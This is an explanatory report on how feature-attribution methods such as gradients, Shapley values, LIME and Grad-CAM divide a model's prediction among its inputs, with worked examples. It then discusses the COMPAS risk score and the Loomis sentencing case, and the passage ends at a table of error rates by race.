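# Attributing a model's prediction to its input features, and why high-stakes decisions call for it

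## What it means to attribute a prediction to its input features

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model, such as one about a defendant or an X-ray. It assigns a number to each piece of information given to the model, measuring how much that piece contributed to the prediction. Such methods are in demand because the most accurate models on large modern datasets are often so complex that even experts struggle to interpret them, as Lundberg and Lee (2017) note at the start of *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Without an explanation, a prediction from such a model is a poor basis for a prison sentence or a diagnosis.

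A *model* here is a function that a computer has learned from past examples. Its inputs are *features*, such as a defendant's age, a pixel of an image or a word of a sentence. Its output for each case is a *score*, such as a risk rating or the probability of a disease. In an example from *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024), a neural network predicts whether a patient in critical care will die, using features such as the patient's age and a pre-existing condition.

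The usual formal definition comes from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017). In it, F is the model, x = (x₁, …, xₙ) lists the features of the case, and x′ is the *baseline*, a second input chosen for comparison with the case. An *attribution* of the score F(x) relative to x′ is a list of numbers A(x, x′) = (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of feature xᵢ to F(x). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a recent survey of the field, gives almost the same definition.

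Sundararajan and colleagues argue that attribution needs a baseline because anyone who blames an outcome on a cause implicitly compares it with what would have happened without that cause. The baseline represents the absence of the cause. For a network that recognises objects, they use an all-black image. Sarpong and Commey list other common choices, including the population average, cases drawn from the training data, and a blurred copy of the image.

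The definition requires one signed number per feature but leaves "contribution" undefined. Much of the disagreement about attribution methods is about what that word means. Haufe and colleagues think it unreasonable to call a set of numbers an explanation until they have a well-defined interpretation.

### A risk score with two features

There is one kind of model for which the meaning is hardly in doubt. Suppose a court uses this formula to rate the risk that a person will reoffend, where "priors" is the number of previous convictions:

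score = 4 + priors − 0.1 × age

A person aged 25 with 5 priors scores 4 + 5 − 2.5 = 6.5. The baseline is a person aged 40 with 2 priors, who scores 4 + 2 − 4 = 2. The 4.5-point gap between them splits as follows.

| | Baseline person | Person at hand | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priors | 2 | 5 | +3 |
| Age | 40 | 25 | +1.5 |
| Score | 2 | 6.5 | +4.5 in total |

Three more convictions than the baseline, at one point each, add 3 points to the score, and fifteen fewer years, at a tenth of a point each, add 1.5. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so a feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between its value and the baseline. Lundberg and Lee arrive at the same formula, using the feature's average value as the baseline.

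The score is invented but plausible. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that a simple linear predictor with two features performed nearly as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment program that courts use, did with 137. The two features were the defendant's age and number of prior convictions, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018).

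The contributions in the table add up to exactly the gap between the two scores. This property is *completeness*:

a₁ + … + aₙ = F(x) − F(x′)

Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the model's score for the input and its score for a baseline input. Sundararajan and colleagues treat this as a sanity check that the attributions leave nothing out. They think it matters most where people use the score as a quantity, as an insurer does in setting a premium, and less where only the top-ranked label counts.

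Completeness holds relative to a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the attributions considerably. Practitioners often debug a linear model by multiplying each weight by the feature's value, which amounts to choosing a baseline of zero. Here that baseline is a newborn with a clean record and a score of 4. For the 25-year-old, this method gives +5 for priors and −2.5 for age. Age lowers the score relative to the newborn but raises it relative to a 40-year-old, so an attribution needs to be reported with its baseline.

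Now suppose the features interact, so that each conviction counts double for anyone under 30. The baseline person still scores 2, but the 25-year-old now scores 4 + 10 − 2.5 = 11.5, which leaves 9.5 points to divide between age and priors. If we change the baseline person's priors first, the score rises by 3, and changing the age then adds 6.5. If we change the age first, the score rises by 3.5, and changing the priors then adds 6. Both splits are complete. But 5 of the 6.5 points that the first split assigns to age exist only because the person is young *and* has a record, and nothing in the formula justifies assigning them to one feature rather than the other.

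Even a small image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 input features, and a deep network passes them through many non-linear layers. As a result, no single weight gives a pixel's contribution to the prediction, and non-linear models in general allow several defensible ways to attribute a prediction to its features.

### How the methods arose

Some of the earliest work, by Robnik-Šikonja, Štrumbelj and Kononenko in 2008, compared a model's prediction for a case with what it would be if some features were missing. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed using the gradient, the rate at which the predicted probability changes as each feature changes. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the gradient to deep image networks. They started with a linear score, in which the size of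 a pixel's weight measures its importance. This reasoning fails for a highly non-linear network, so they approximated the network with a linear function near the image. The sizes of that function's weights, displayed as a picture, form a *saliency map*, in which the bright pixels are those where a tiny change moves the score most.

Several general-purpose methods followed in 2016 and 2017. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple model to the complicated model's behaviour around a single case. Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients, and Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP after showing that six existing methods shared the same additive form. There are now dozens of methods. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) points out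 that researchers also attribute a model's behaviour to its training data and to its internal components. Those are separate lines of work, and this report covers only attribution to input features.

### One case and the whole dataset

Before the work of Baehrens and colleagues, most methods for finding important features ranked them over an entire dataset. Such a ranking is useful to someone choosing which features to collect, but it can mislead about a particular person. The original risk score gives someone aged 20 with 2 priors a 4, which is two points above the baseline, and both points come from age. Telling this person that convictions usually affect the score most would not help them.

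Baehrens and colleagues trained a model on 2,000 compounds to predict whether a compound causes mutations in DNA, using counts of 142 molecular fragments as the features. They then computed an explanation for each of 4,512 other compounds. Across the test set, the presence of an epoxide, a fragment that chemists know to be toxic, generally pushed the prediction towards "mutagenic". But it did not do so in steroids, and nearly all the steroids with an epoxide had gradients just below zero. Chemists had reported in 1983 that steroids are immune to this effect. The model had learned the exception, which an average over all compounds would have hidden.

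An attribution for one case explains the model's prediction, whether or not that prediction is right. Baehrens and colleagues state that their explanations concern the label the algorithm gave, however large its error. If the model wrongly rates a harmless person as dangerous, a good attribution shows which features produced that rating.

### What moved the model and what happens in the world

*Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) describes attribution as an inherently causal question. It is causal in the sense that it concerns the effect of an input on the network's output. The paper distinguishes this from finding causal relationships within the data. Changing the entry for prior convictions from 5 to 2 lowers the risk score by 3 points, but this does not mean that erasing three convictions from the person's record would make a new crime less likely,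 since the person would be the same.

*Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues in the SHAP software's own documentation, says that SHAP is useful for explaining what a model is doing. It warns against also using those explanations to infer what a decision maker should change in the world, which it describes as a tempting next step.

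*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives an example of how much the two interpretations can differ. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. In the paper's simplified formula, the glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrates eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random noise. A reading of 125 is exactly what the formula gives, before noise, for a patient with diabetes who ate no carbohydrates (85 + 40) or a patient without diabetes who ate 100 units (85 + 0.4 × 100). For the same glucose reading, a good predictor therefore assigns a lower probability of diabetes when the patient ate more carbohydrates.

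Martin and Haufe computed Shapley values for this problem. A Shapley value is a feature's average effect on the score over all the orders in which features can be added. The value for high carbohydrate intake was negative. If that were a fact about the disease, a big breakfast would protect against diabetes, which is absurd. They conclude that attributions need knowledge of what causes what, and propose a modified Shapley value that uses this knowledge and is zero for carbohydrates.

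Which number is correct depends on the question. Zero is right for anyone studying the disease, because carbohydrate intake has no effect on whether this patient has diabetes. But it would be wrong as a description of the predictor, which uses the breakfast to interpret the reading, as it should. The same thing can happen with less obvious features. Haufe and colleagues imagine a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure varies with age, a good model will still use age to correct the reading, and an attribution may then show age as important even though it is unrelated to the disease.

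### Faithfulness and plausibility

All of this assumes that the attribution describes the model correctly, and it may not. A model's *reliance* on a feature is its actual use of that feature. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities that earlier work often conflated. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's real reasoning process. For an attribution, this means how accurately it reports the model's reliance on each feature. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to people.

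A faulty method might credit all 4.5 points in the first version of the risk score to priors and none to age. This would be false, since the true split is 3 for priors and 1.5 for age, but it would pass the test of completeness because 4.5 plus 0 is 4.5. A judge who believes that a criminal record ought to count and youth ought not might well find it more convincing than the true split. Jacovi and Goldberg, who also use the example of a judge and a prediction of reoffending, suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case of all, because the judge takes it for the model's reasoning and acts on it.

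An attribution can also look wrong and still be faithful. Suppose a saliency map for a chest X-ray highlights a mark that the hospital's equipment prints in the corner. If the model relied on the mark, the map is faithful and reveals a *shortcut*, a feature that predicted the label in the training data for a reason that will not hold elsewhere. The fault is then a *model error*. If the model ignored the mark, the map is unfaithful, and the fault is a *method error*.

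Anyone can check whether an explanation of a two-feature formula is faithful or merely plausible, but looking at an explanation of a deep network does not settle the question. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgment, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not have needed the explanation, and human approval measures plausibility instead.

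Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree rather than yes or no, and to ask how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs. An explanation simplifies the model, so it loses something, and a determined critic will always find an input on which it is wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this view from them and grades the results of its checks by degree.

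### Three uses

Developers use attributions to find faults in models. Sundararajan and colleagues trained a network to classify questions by the type of answer they need, such as a number, a date, or a yes or no. Most of the attributions made sense ("how many" indicated a number), but they also showed that the network associated the word "charles" with yes-or-no questions.

Attributions can also give reasons to the person a decision affects, such as an applicant whom a bank has refused a loan. They can help an expert decide how much weight to give a model's advice. Ribeiro and colleagues, quoted by Haufe and colleagues, describe a doctor using a model that predicts flu. The explanation shows that sneezing and headache count for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counts against it, and the doctor then decides whether to trust the result.

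Haufe and colleagues doubt that any one method can serve everybody who wants an explanation. A developer who wants to remove unused features needs only a list of those the model relies on. A regulator who finds that a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex also needs to know how the model uses it. The model may be using sex to predict how well the person will work, or to remove the influence of sex from the other features, and the attribution can look the same in both cases.

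## How the main methods divide a prediction among the features

Each of these uses needs numbers, and the main methods can compute quite different ones from the same prediction. Two tiny models show how. Both take two features, x₁ for fever and x₂ for a rash, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. The AND model gives a score of 1 only if the patient has both symptoms, while the OR model gives 1 if the patient has at least one.

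AND: F = x₁ × x₂

OR: F = x₁ + x₂ − x₁ × x₂

The patient has both symptoms (1, 1), and the baseline is a patient with neither (0, 0). Both models score the baseline 0 and the patient 1, so there is one point to divide between fever and rash.

### Gradients

A gradient method takes a model, a case and one score, such as the probability of pneumonia, and returns the slope of that score with respect to each feature:

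aᵢ = ∂F/∂xᵢ, measured at the case x

A single backward pass, an operation also used in training, computes all of a neural network's slopes, so the method takes little computation even for a large image. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that a colour pixel has three slopes, for red, green and blue, and that early saliency maps show only the largest, with its sign dropped. A reader therefore can't tell whether a pixel supports the diagnosis or counts against it.

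A slope is a rate, and a rate is not yet a contribution. In the first version of the risk score, the slope for priors is 1 for every defendant, including one with no priors at all. *Gradient × input* corrects for this by multiplying each slope by the feature's value or, if there is a baseline, by the feature's distance from it:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∂F/∂xᵢ

For the 25-year-old with 5 priors, this gives the correct +3 and +1.5. Words need one more step, because a language model represents each word as a long list of numbers. In *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026) multiply each number by its slope and add the products to get one figure per word. According to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), researchers who study the internals of language models rediscovered the same product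 and call it attribution patching.

Both versions break down when the score has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with a single feature:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. If a model's score is 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the score rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. If x = 2 and the baseline is 0, x must account for the whole 1-point rise, since it is the only feature. But the curve is flat at x = 2, so the gradient is 0, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 from the baseline gives x an attribution of 0.

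This is called *saturation*. The gradient correctly shows that a small change in x would not affect the score here, but it doesn't explain how the score reached 1. This matters in practice because when a classifier gives a diagnosis a probability near 1, that probability has little room to rise, and the features that raised it can have gradients close to zero.

The OR model is saturated at (1, 1) because either symptom alone takes the score to 1. Its slopes are 1 − x₂ and 1 − x₁, which are both 0. The AND model's slopes are x₂ and x₁, which are both 1. So gradient × input assigns a total of two points for AND and none for OR, although each model has one point to divide.

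### Removing one feature at a time

The next method, often called occlusion, needs no access to the inside of the model. It replaces one feature with its baseline value, runs the model again and records the drop:

aᵢ = F(x) − F(x with xᵢ replaced by xᵢ′)

Replacing each feature in turn with its baseline value takes n + 1 runs for n features. When the input is a sentence, the replacement can be a neutral placeholder, as in Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues' work. Because the method takes a full step back to the baseline instead of a tiny one, it gives the correct answer in the one-feature example, f(2) − f(0) = 1.

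It does no better than the gradient on the two-symptom models. Under AND, removing either symptom drops the score from 1 to 0, so each gets 1. Under OR, removing either symptom changes nothing because the other is still there, so each gets 0. Each number correctly measures how much the score drops without that symptom, but in neither model do the two numbers add up to the score of 1. The OR result is more worrying for a doctor, since a patient with two clear but redundant signs of a disease would get an explanation in which neither sign matters.

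### Shapley values

Single removal is limited because it tests each feature only when all the others are present. A Shapley value accounts for the feature's effect alongside every possible combination of the others. Suppose we start from the baseline and switch the features to their actual values one at a time. A feature's Shapley value is the change in score when that feature is switched, averaged over all possible orders.

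Under AND, whichever symptom comes first adds 0 and the second adds 1. Each symptom comes first in one of the two orders, so each averages ½. Under OR, the first symptom adds 1 and the second adds 0, so each again averages ½. For the risk score in which convictions count double for anyone under 30, averaging the two ways of splitting the 9.5 points gives 4.5 to priors and 5 to age.

The general formula groups together the orders that lead to the same comparison:

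φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of features that leaves out feature i, including the empty group. The term v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present, so the second bracket is how much feature i adds to the score when it joins S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two features, this share is always ½.

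Shapley values always satisfy completeness, while single removal does not always do so. However, single removal distinguishes AND from OR, whereas Shapley values give both models the same attributions, ½ and ½. If the patient's fever turned out to be a misreading, the score would fall to 0 under AND and stay at 1 under OR, but the Shapley values don't show which would happen.

The other difficulty is the amount of computation. An exact calculation needs v(S) for all 2ⁿ groups of features. For 20 features that is 1,048,576 groups, and Sarpong and Commey consider exact evaluation generally infeasible with more features than that. COMPAS has 137 features, so it would need about 1.7 × 10⁴¹ groups. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that for an image of 100 by 100 pixels, even a single order of the pixels takes 10,000 runs of the network.

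Lundberg and Lee's SHAP is therefore mostly a family of ways to compute or estimate these values. The simplest estimate averages over a random sample of orders, and halving its typical error takes four times as many orders. For models made of decision trees, TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to compute exact values in a manageable time. Other models can still require a lot of computation. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained 9,000 credit predictions with ten features each. They allowed 1,024 groups of features per prediction and filled in the absent features from 100 past cases, which comes to roughly 920 million model evaluations. This took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

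### Local surrogate models

LIME makes many altered copies of the case, for example by deleting random words from a sentence, and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear formula g, the simple stand-in for the model, to the resulting scores, giving more weight to the copies that resemble the original. The attributions are the coefficients b₁, …, bₙ that minimise

Σ w(z) × [ F(z) − g(z) ]², where g(z) = b₀ + b₁z₁ + … + bₙzₙ

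Here zᵢ is 1 if a copy keeps feature i and 0 if not, F(z) is the model's score for the copy, and w(z) is the copy's weight.

Someone has to choose how quickly a copy's weight falls as features are removed, and that choice affects the coefficients. The two-symptom patient has four possible copies. If all four count equally, both coefficients are ½ for both models, the same as the Shapley values. If the copy with both symptoms removed counts for almost nothing, both coefficients approach 1 for AND and 0 for OR, the same values as single removal. If each removed symptom halves the weight, both coefficients are ⅔ for AND and ⅓ for OR.

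| Method | AND (fever, rash) | OR (fever, rash) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Removing one feature | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| LIME, weight halved per removal | ⅔, ⅔ | ⅓, ⅓ |
| Shapley value | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |

Lundberg and Lee found a weighting that makes this kind of regression return Shapley values exactly, given all the copies. Their method, KernelSHAP, gives a copy that keeps k of the n features the weight

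w = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of n. With ten features, a copy that keeps one of them weighs 70 times as much as a copy that keeps five. At k = 0 and k = n the formula divides by zero. KernelSHAP treats those weights as infinite, so the fitted line has to match the model exactly at the baseline and at the case, and that forces the coefficients to add up to the whole difference. Ordinary LIME has no such constraint, which is why its figures for AND in the table total 1⅓.

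SHAP and LIME can also differ in their units. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), a SHAP value is an amount of probability, whereas a LIME coefficient is an amount per standard deviation of the feature. A SHAP value of 0.2 therefore cannot be compared directly with a LIME coefficient of 0.2, and the comparison has to use rankings or each feature's share of the total.

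### Passing the score back through the network

Another family of methods starts at the output of a neural network and distributes the score backward, layer by layer, until it reaches the features. In *layer-wise relevance propagation*, or LRP, each unit passes its share of the score back to the units that fed it. The basic version divides that share in proportion to what each of them contributed. For example, if a unit's share is 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 6 and 2. The total stays the same at every layer, so the features' shares add up to the whole score.

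Wang and colleagues explain that one common version of LRP gives the same result as gradient × input, up to a scaling factor and some numerical details. Other versions use different rules, and some of them suit modern language models. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) applied two such versions to language-model errors. With one of them, masking the top-ranked pieces of the input, two on average, was enough to turn the model away from its wrong answer in every case, while rankings from plain gradients failed in some cases.

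DeepLIFT also runs the network on the baseline, and it passes back differences from that run instead of gradients, which avoids the problem of saturation. For example, when x goes from 0 to 2 in f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0. The output changes by half as much as the input, so DeepLIFT uses an average slope of ½, whereas the gradient at x = 2 is 0. Multiplying ½ by the change of 2 in x gives 1, which is the correct change in f.

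*Grad-CAM*, a common choice for medical images, works with regions instead of single pixels. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a stack of small maps A₁, …, A_K, each showing where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM computes the slope of the class score with respect to every position in a map and averages those slopes into one weight per map, ωₖ. The final heatmap is

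ReLU(ω₁A₁ + … + ω_K A_K)

The ReLU sets every negative value to zero, so a region that counts against the diagnosis looks the same as one that doesn't affect it. The maps in that layer are also much coarser than the image, so a Grad-CAM heatmap can highlight part of a lung but not a fine line within it.

### What stands for an absent feature

Most of these methods depend on what the score would be without some feature. But a model that takes age as an input can't run without a value for it, so another value has to replace the real one. The simplest choice is a fixed baseline value.

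A baseline of zero reversed the apparent effect of age in the linear risk score, but it amounts to comparing a defendant with a newborn, which no court would do. A sensible baseline can also reverse the effect. We could compare the same 25-year-old with 5 priors to a 23-year-old with 4, perhaps because that is typical of the people the court sees. The baseline score is then 4 + 4 − 2.3 = 5.7, and the 25-year-old still scores 6.5.

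| Baseline | Priors | Age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 40, 2 priors | +3 | +1.5 | +4.5 |
| Aged 23, 4 priors | +1 | −0.2 | +0.8 |

Age now counts slightly in the defendant's favour instead of against them. Because the model is linear, gradient × input, single removal and Shapley values all give the same numbers in the table. Both rows are correct answers to different questions, and a defence lawyer and a prosecutor could each pick the row that suits them.

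When the baseline for an image is black, single removal, gradient × input and Shapley values all give zero to any pixel that is already black, because it doesn't differ from the baseline. If the sign of disease is a dark patch, those methods will miss the darkest part of it.

SHAP usually avoids a single baseline by drawing replacement values from a *background* set of real cases and averaging the scores. Hwang and colleagues stress that changing the background changes the Shapley value being estimated. They tested a popular shortcut that saves time by replacing the background cases with a few cluster averages. The shortcut made SHAP much more repeatable from one run to the next, but it also changed the quantity being estimated. On one credit dataset, the top three features differed substantially from those under the full background in between 78% and 90% of the explanations.

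When we draw from a background set, we still have to choose which cases to draw from, and the choice matters when features are related. Suppose the model is F = x₁, and a second feature x₂ always equals x₁. For example, the court's file might list the number of convictions twice, from two agencies, while the model uses only the first entry. Suppose also that the values are scaled so that the average person has 0 and the defendant has 1 in both entries.

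*Marginal* replacement draws the absent features from the whole background, regardless of the values of the features that are present. If only x₂ is present, x₁ takes its average value and the score is 0. So x₂ adds nothing in any order, and the Shapley values are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

*Conditional* replacement draws only from cases that match the features present. If only x₂ = 1 is present, every matching case also has x₁ = 1, so the score is 1. Either feature alone raises the score from 0 to 1, as in the OR model. The Shapley values are therefore ½ and ½, which gives x₂ half the credit for a prediction the model made without using it.

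Marginal replacement gives the right answer here if the aim is to report how much the model relies on each feature, but it runs the model on impossible cases in which the two entries differ. Conditional replacement avoids those cases and shows what information a feature carries about the score, which can also be worth knowing. If x₂ were a defendant's race and x₁ a close stand-in for it, marginal replacement would give race a zero. That would correctly describe the model's formula, but it would do little to reassure the defendant, because the score would still depend on the stand-in.

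The rule used can't be identified from the method's name alone. Sarpong and Commey note that TreeSHAP has a version for each rule, and that the two versions give different attributions whenever features are correlated.

### How far the methods disagree on real predictions

The methods disagree on real models as well as toy ones. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of this disagreement and compared six methods on four datasets. One dataset held seven features for each of 4,937 defendants whom COMPAS had scored. The researchers trained a neural network on it and compared how each pair of methods ranked the features, using a rank correlation that is 1 when the two orders are the same and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For 10 of the 15 pairs, the correlation was negative for multiple defendants.

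The formulas explain which methods agreed. The plain gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the case. Gradient × input agreed well with integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the baseline. The two groups disagreed strongly with each other, as expected, because the first gives rates of change and the second gives contributions. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement, because the researchers gave the sampling methods either enough samples for their results to stabilize or far more than the usual number.

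The methods agreed less on text. For most pairs of methods, under 10% of the 11 top-ranked words in news sentences held the same position in both lists. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP, which worked on whole patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which worked on single pixels, had one of 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they often encountered such disagreements in their own work. In 86% of responses to a separate survey, people either settled the disagreements with an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them.

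A 2026 credit-risk study, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, had similar results. Over the whole dataset, SHAP and LIME agreed on eight of the ten most important features but ordered them differently. LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owns a home outright, ranked eleventh under SHAP. This much agreement is good for somebody choosing which data to collect, but it isn't much help to an applicant who wants to know the main reason for a refusal.

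Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues compared the 20 top-ranked words from five methods on medical abstracts. They measured overlap by dividing the number of words two lists shared by the number of distinct words across both, and the average was 0.27. Two lists of 20 with eight words in common would score 0.25. All five methods picked out "metastatic" in an abstract about a melanoma, but no word appeared on all five lists for an abstract from a vague "general" category. The comparison used only five abstracts, one per category, so it can show that methods disagree but gives little evidence of how often.

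How much the methods disagree also depends on the model. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* reports that SHAP and LIME shared four of their top five features at every disease stage when the model was a random forest. With logistic regression, they shared an average of 2.5, and only one at one of the stages. Oddly, the methods agreed less on the simpler model, so choosing a simple model does not guarantee agreement.

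Some of the gap is estimation error, which more computing can reduce. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested KernelSHAP and LIME on a transparent model whose overall feature importances are known exactly. The rank correlation between KernelSHAP's ranking and the true one rose from 0.72 with 25 explained cases to 0.87 with 500, while LIME's stayed near 0.63.

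Two runs of SHAP can explain the same prediction differently. Hwang and colleagues describe a loan applicant, Alice, whose application a model has refused. One run attributes the refusal mainly to the amount of the loan, her existing credit lines and the loan's duration. A second run, on the same model and application, names her savings, her current account and her credit history. On one large credit dataset, with a neural network and 100 background cases, the top feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. On two smaller datasets, the usual top feature ranked first in about 96% of runs or more. The rankings varied more on the large dataset probably because several features had nearly equal attributions, so tiny changes in the numbers could reorder them.

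Agreement among several methods doesn't by itself show that their explanation is faithful to the model. In *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation*, Bitew, Almaw and colleagues (2026) found some evidence that it can indicate whether a prediction is right. They counted how many of three methods highlighted the parasite in a blood-smear image. The model named the species correctly in 73.8% of cases when none did and in 89.5% when all three did. But the count relies on a box that an annotator has already drawn around the parasite, and a new slide wouldn't have one.

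Methods can also agree simply because they share a setting. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compared explanations of a neural network that detects attacks on computer networks. The rank correlation was −0.137 between LIME and SHAP, but above 0.91 between DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. The second pair used the same rule for choosing a baseline, and according to the paper, their agreement should not be treated as an independent check that either is correct.

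## Why attribution is wanted in sentencing and other legal decisions

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is the best-known example of a score that judges used in sentencing although nobody in the courtroom could explain it. Northpointe, now called equivant, built it to help corrections departments plan supervision and treatment. Several US states later began giving its scores to sentencing judges.

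### What goes into a COMPAS score

Corrections staff fill in a COMPAS assessment from the defendant's criminal file and an interview. *Machine Bias* (2016), a ProPublica investigation by Angwin, Larson and colleagues, reported that the assessment has 137 questions. Many concern the defendant's record, and none concern race. Others ask whether a parent ever went to jail, how many friends take drugs, and whether the defendant agrees that "a hungry person has a right to steal".

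Most of the answers don't affect the risk scores. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, the risk assessment has only six inputs, and the vast majority of the 137 questions serve a separate assessment of needs. But a single input can combine many answers. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, quote the company's formula for the risk of violent reoffending, which amounts to this:

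violence score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

The last three inputs are subscales, each summarizing a group of answers. The company keeps secret the weights and how the answers combine into subscales. The program then turns the raw score into a whole number from 1 to 10 by comparing it with the scores of a reference population.

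How hard it would be to attribute such a score depends on what counts as a feature. With six inputs, exact Shapley values need only 64 groups of features. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) note in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* that at most 26 answers feed the violence score. Treating 26 answers as separate features would require about 67 million groups, which is still far fewer than all 137 answers would need. Attributing the score to the six inputs is easier but less useful to a defendant, who can't find a wrong answer by learning that "history of noncompliance" added a point.

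### How a score reached a judge in Wisconsin

Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the trial judge ordered a background report, which included a COMPAS assessment. Its three bars showed that Loomis had a high risk of misconduct before trial, of any new crime, and of violent crime.

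The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison. The prosecutor urged the judge to use them anyway. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record on supervision and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

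Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, partly because he could not check the accuracy of a score whose formula was a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed. Loomis's report listed 21 questions with his answers, including one that put his earlier arrests at 12, and he could have corrected any errors. He could also have used other evidence to argue that the score was too high. The judge had seen the same report, so the defence had all the information the judge had.

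This last point is true, but only because the judge also didn't know how the score worked. The higher court didn't know either. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the outcome but called the court's lack of understanding "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers, and the court had turned down Northpointe's offer to file a brief on the subject.

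The court did restrict the use of the scores. A judge may not use one to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether a person can safely live under supervision. The judge must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report containing a COMPAS assessment must warn the judge that the weights are secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have questioned whether they rate minority offenders as high risk disproportionately often. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in 2017.

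Loomis's sentence stood partly because the trial judge later said that it would have been exactly the same without COMPAS. His statement amounts to a single-removal test in which COMPAS contributed zero to the decision.

Angwin and colleagues describe another Wisconsin case, that of Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. The prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in county jail, but the judge saw Zilly's COMPAS scores and gave him two years in state prison. On appeal, Tim Brennan, who co-founded Northpointe, testified that he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing. The judge then cut the prison term to 18 months and said he would probably have chosen that term if he had never seen the scores, which suggests that they had added about six months.

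No one can verify either judge's figure. The zero in Loomis's case is also ambiguous, like the zeros that single removal gives for the OR model. If the other reasons were enough for a prison sentence, removing the score would change nothing, even if the score alone would also have been enough.

### Working out the formula from outside

Angwin and colleagues collected the scores of over 7,000 people whom police in Broward County, Florida, had arrested during 2013 and 2014. They then looked up who faced new charges within two years. Of the people whom COMPAS rated likely to commit any crime, 61% went on to do so. For violent crime the figure was 20%. The errors also differed by race:

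| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 23.5% | 44.9% |
| Rated lower risk, among those who did reoffend | 47.7% | 28.0% |

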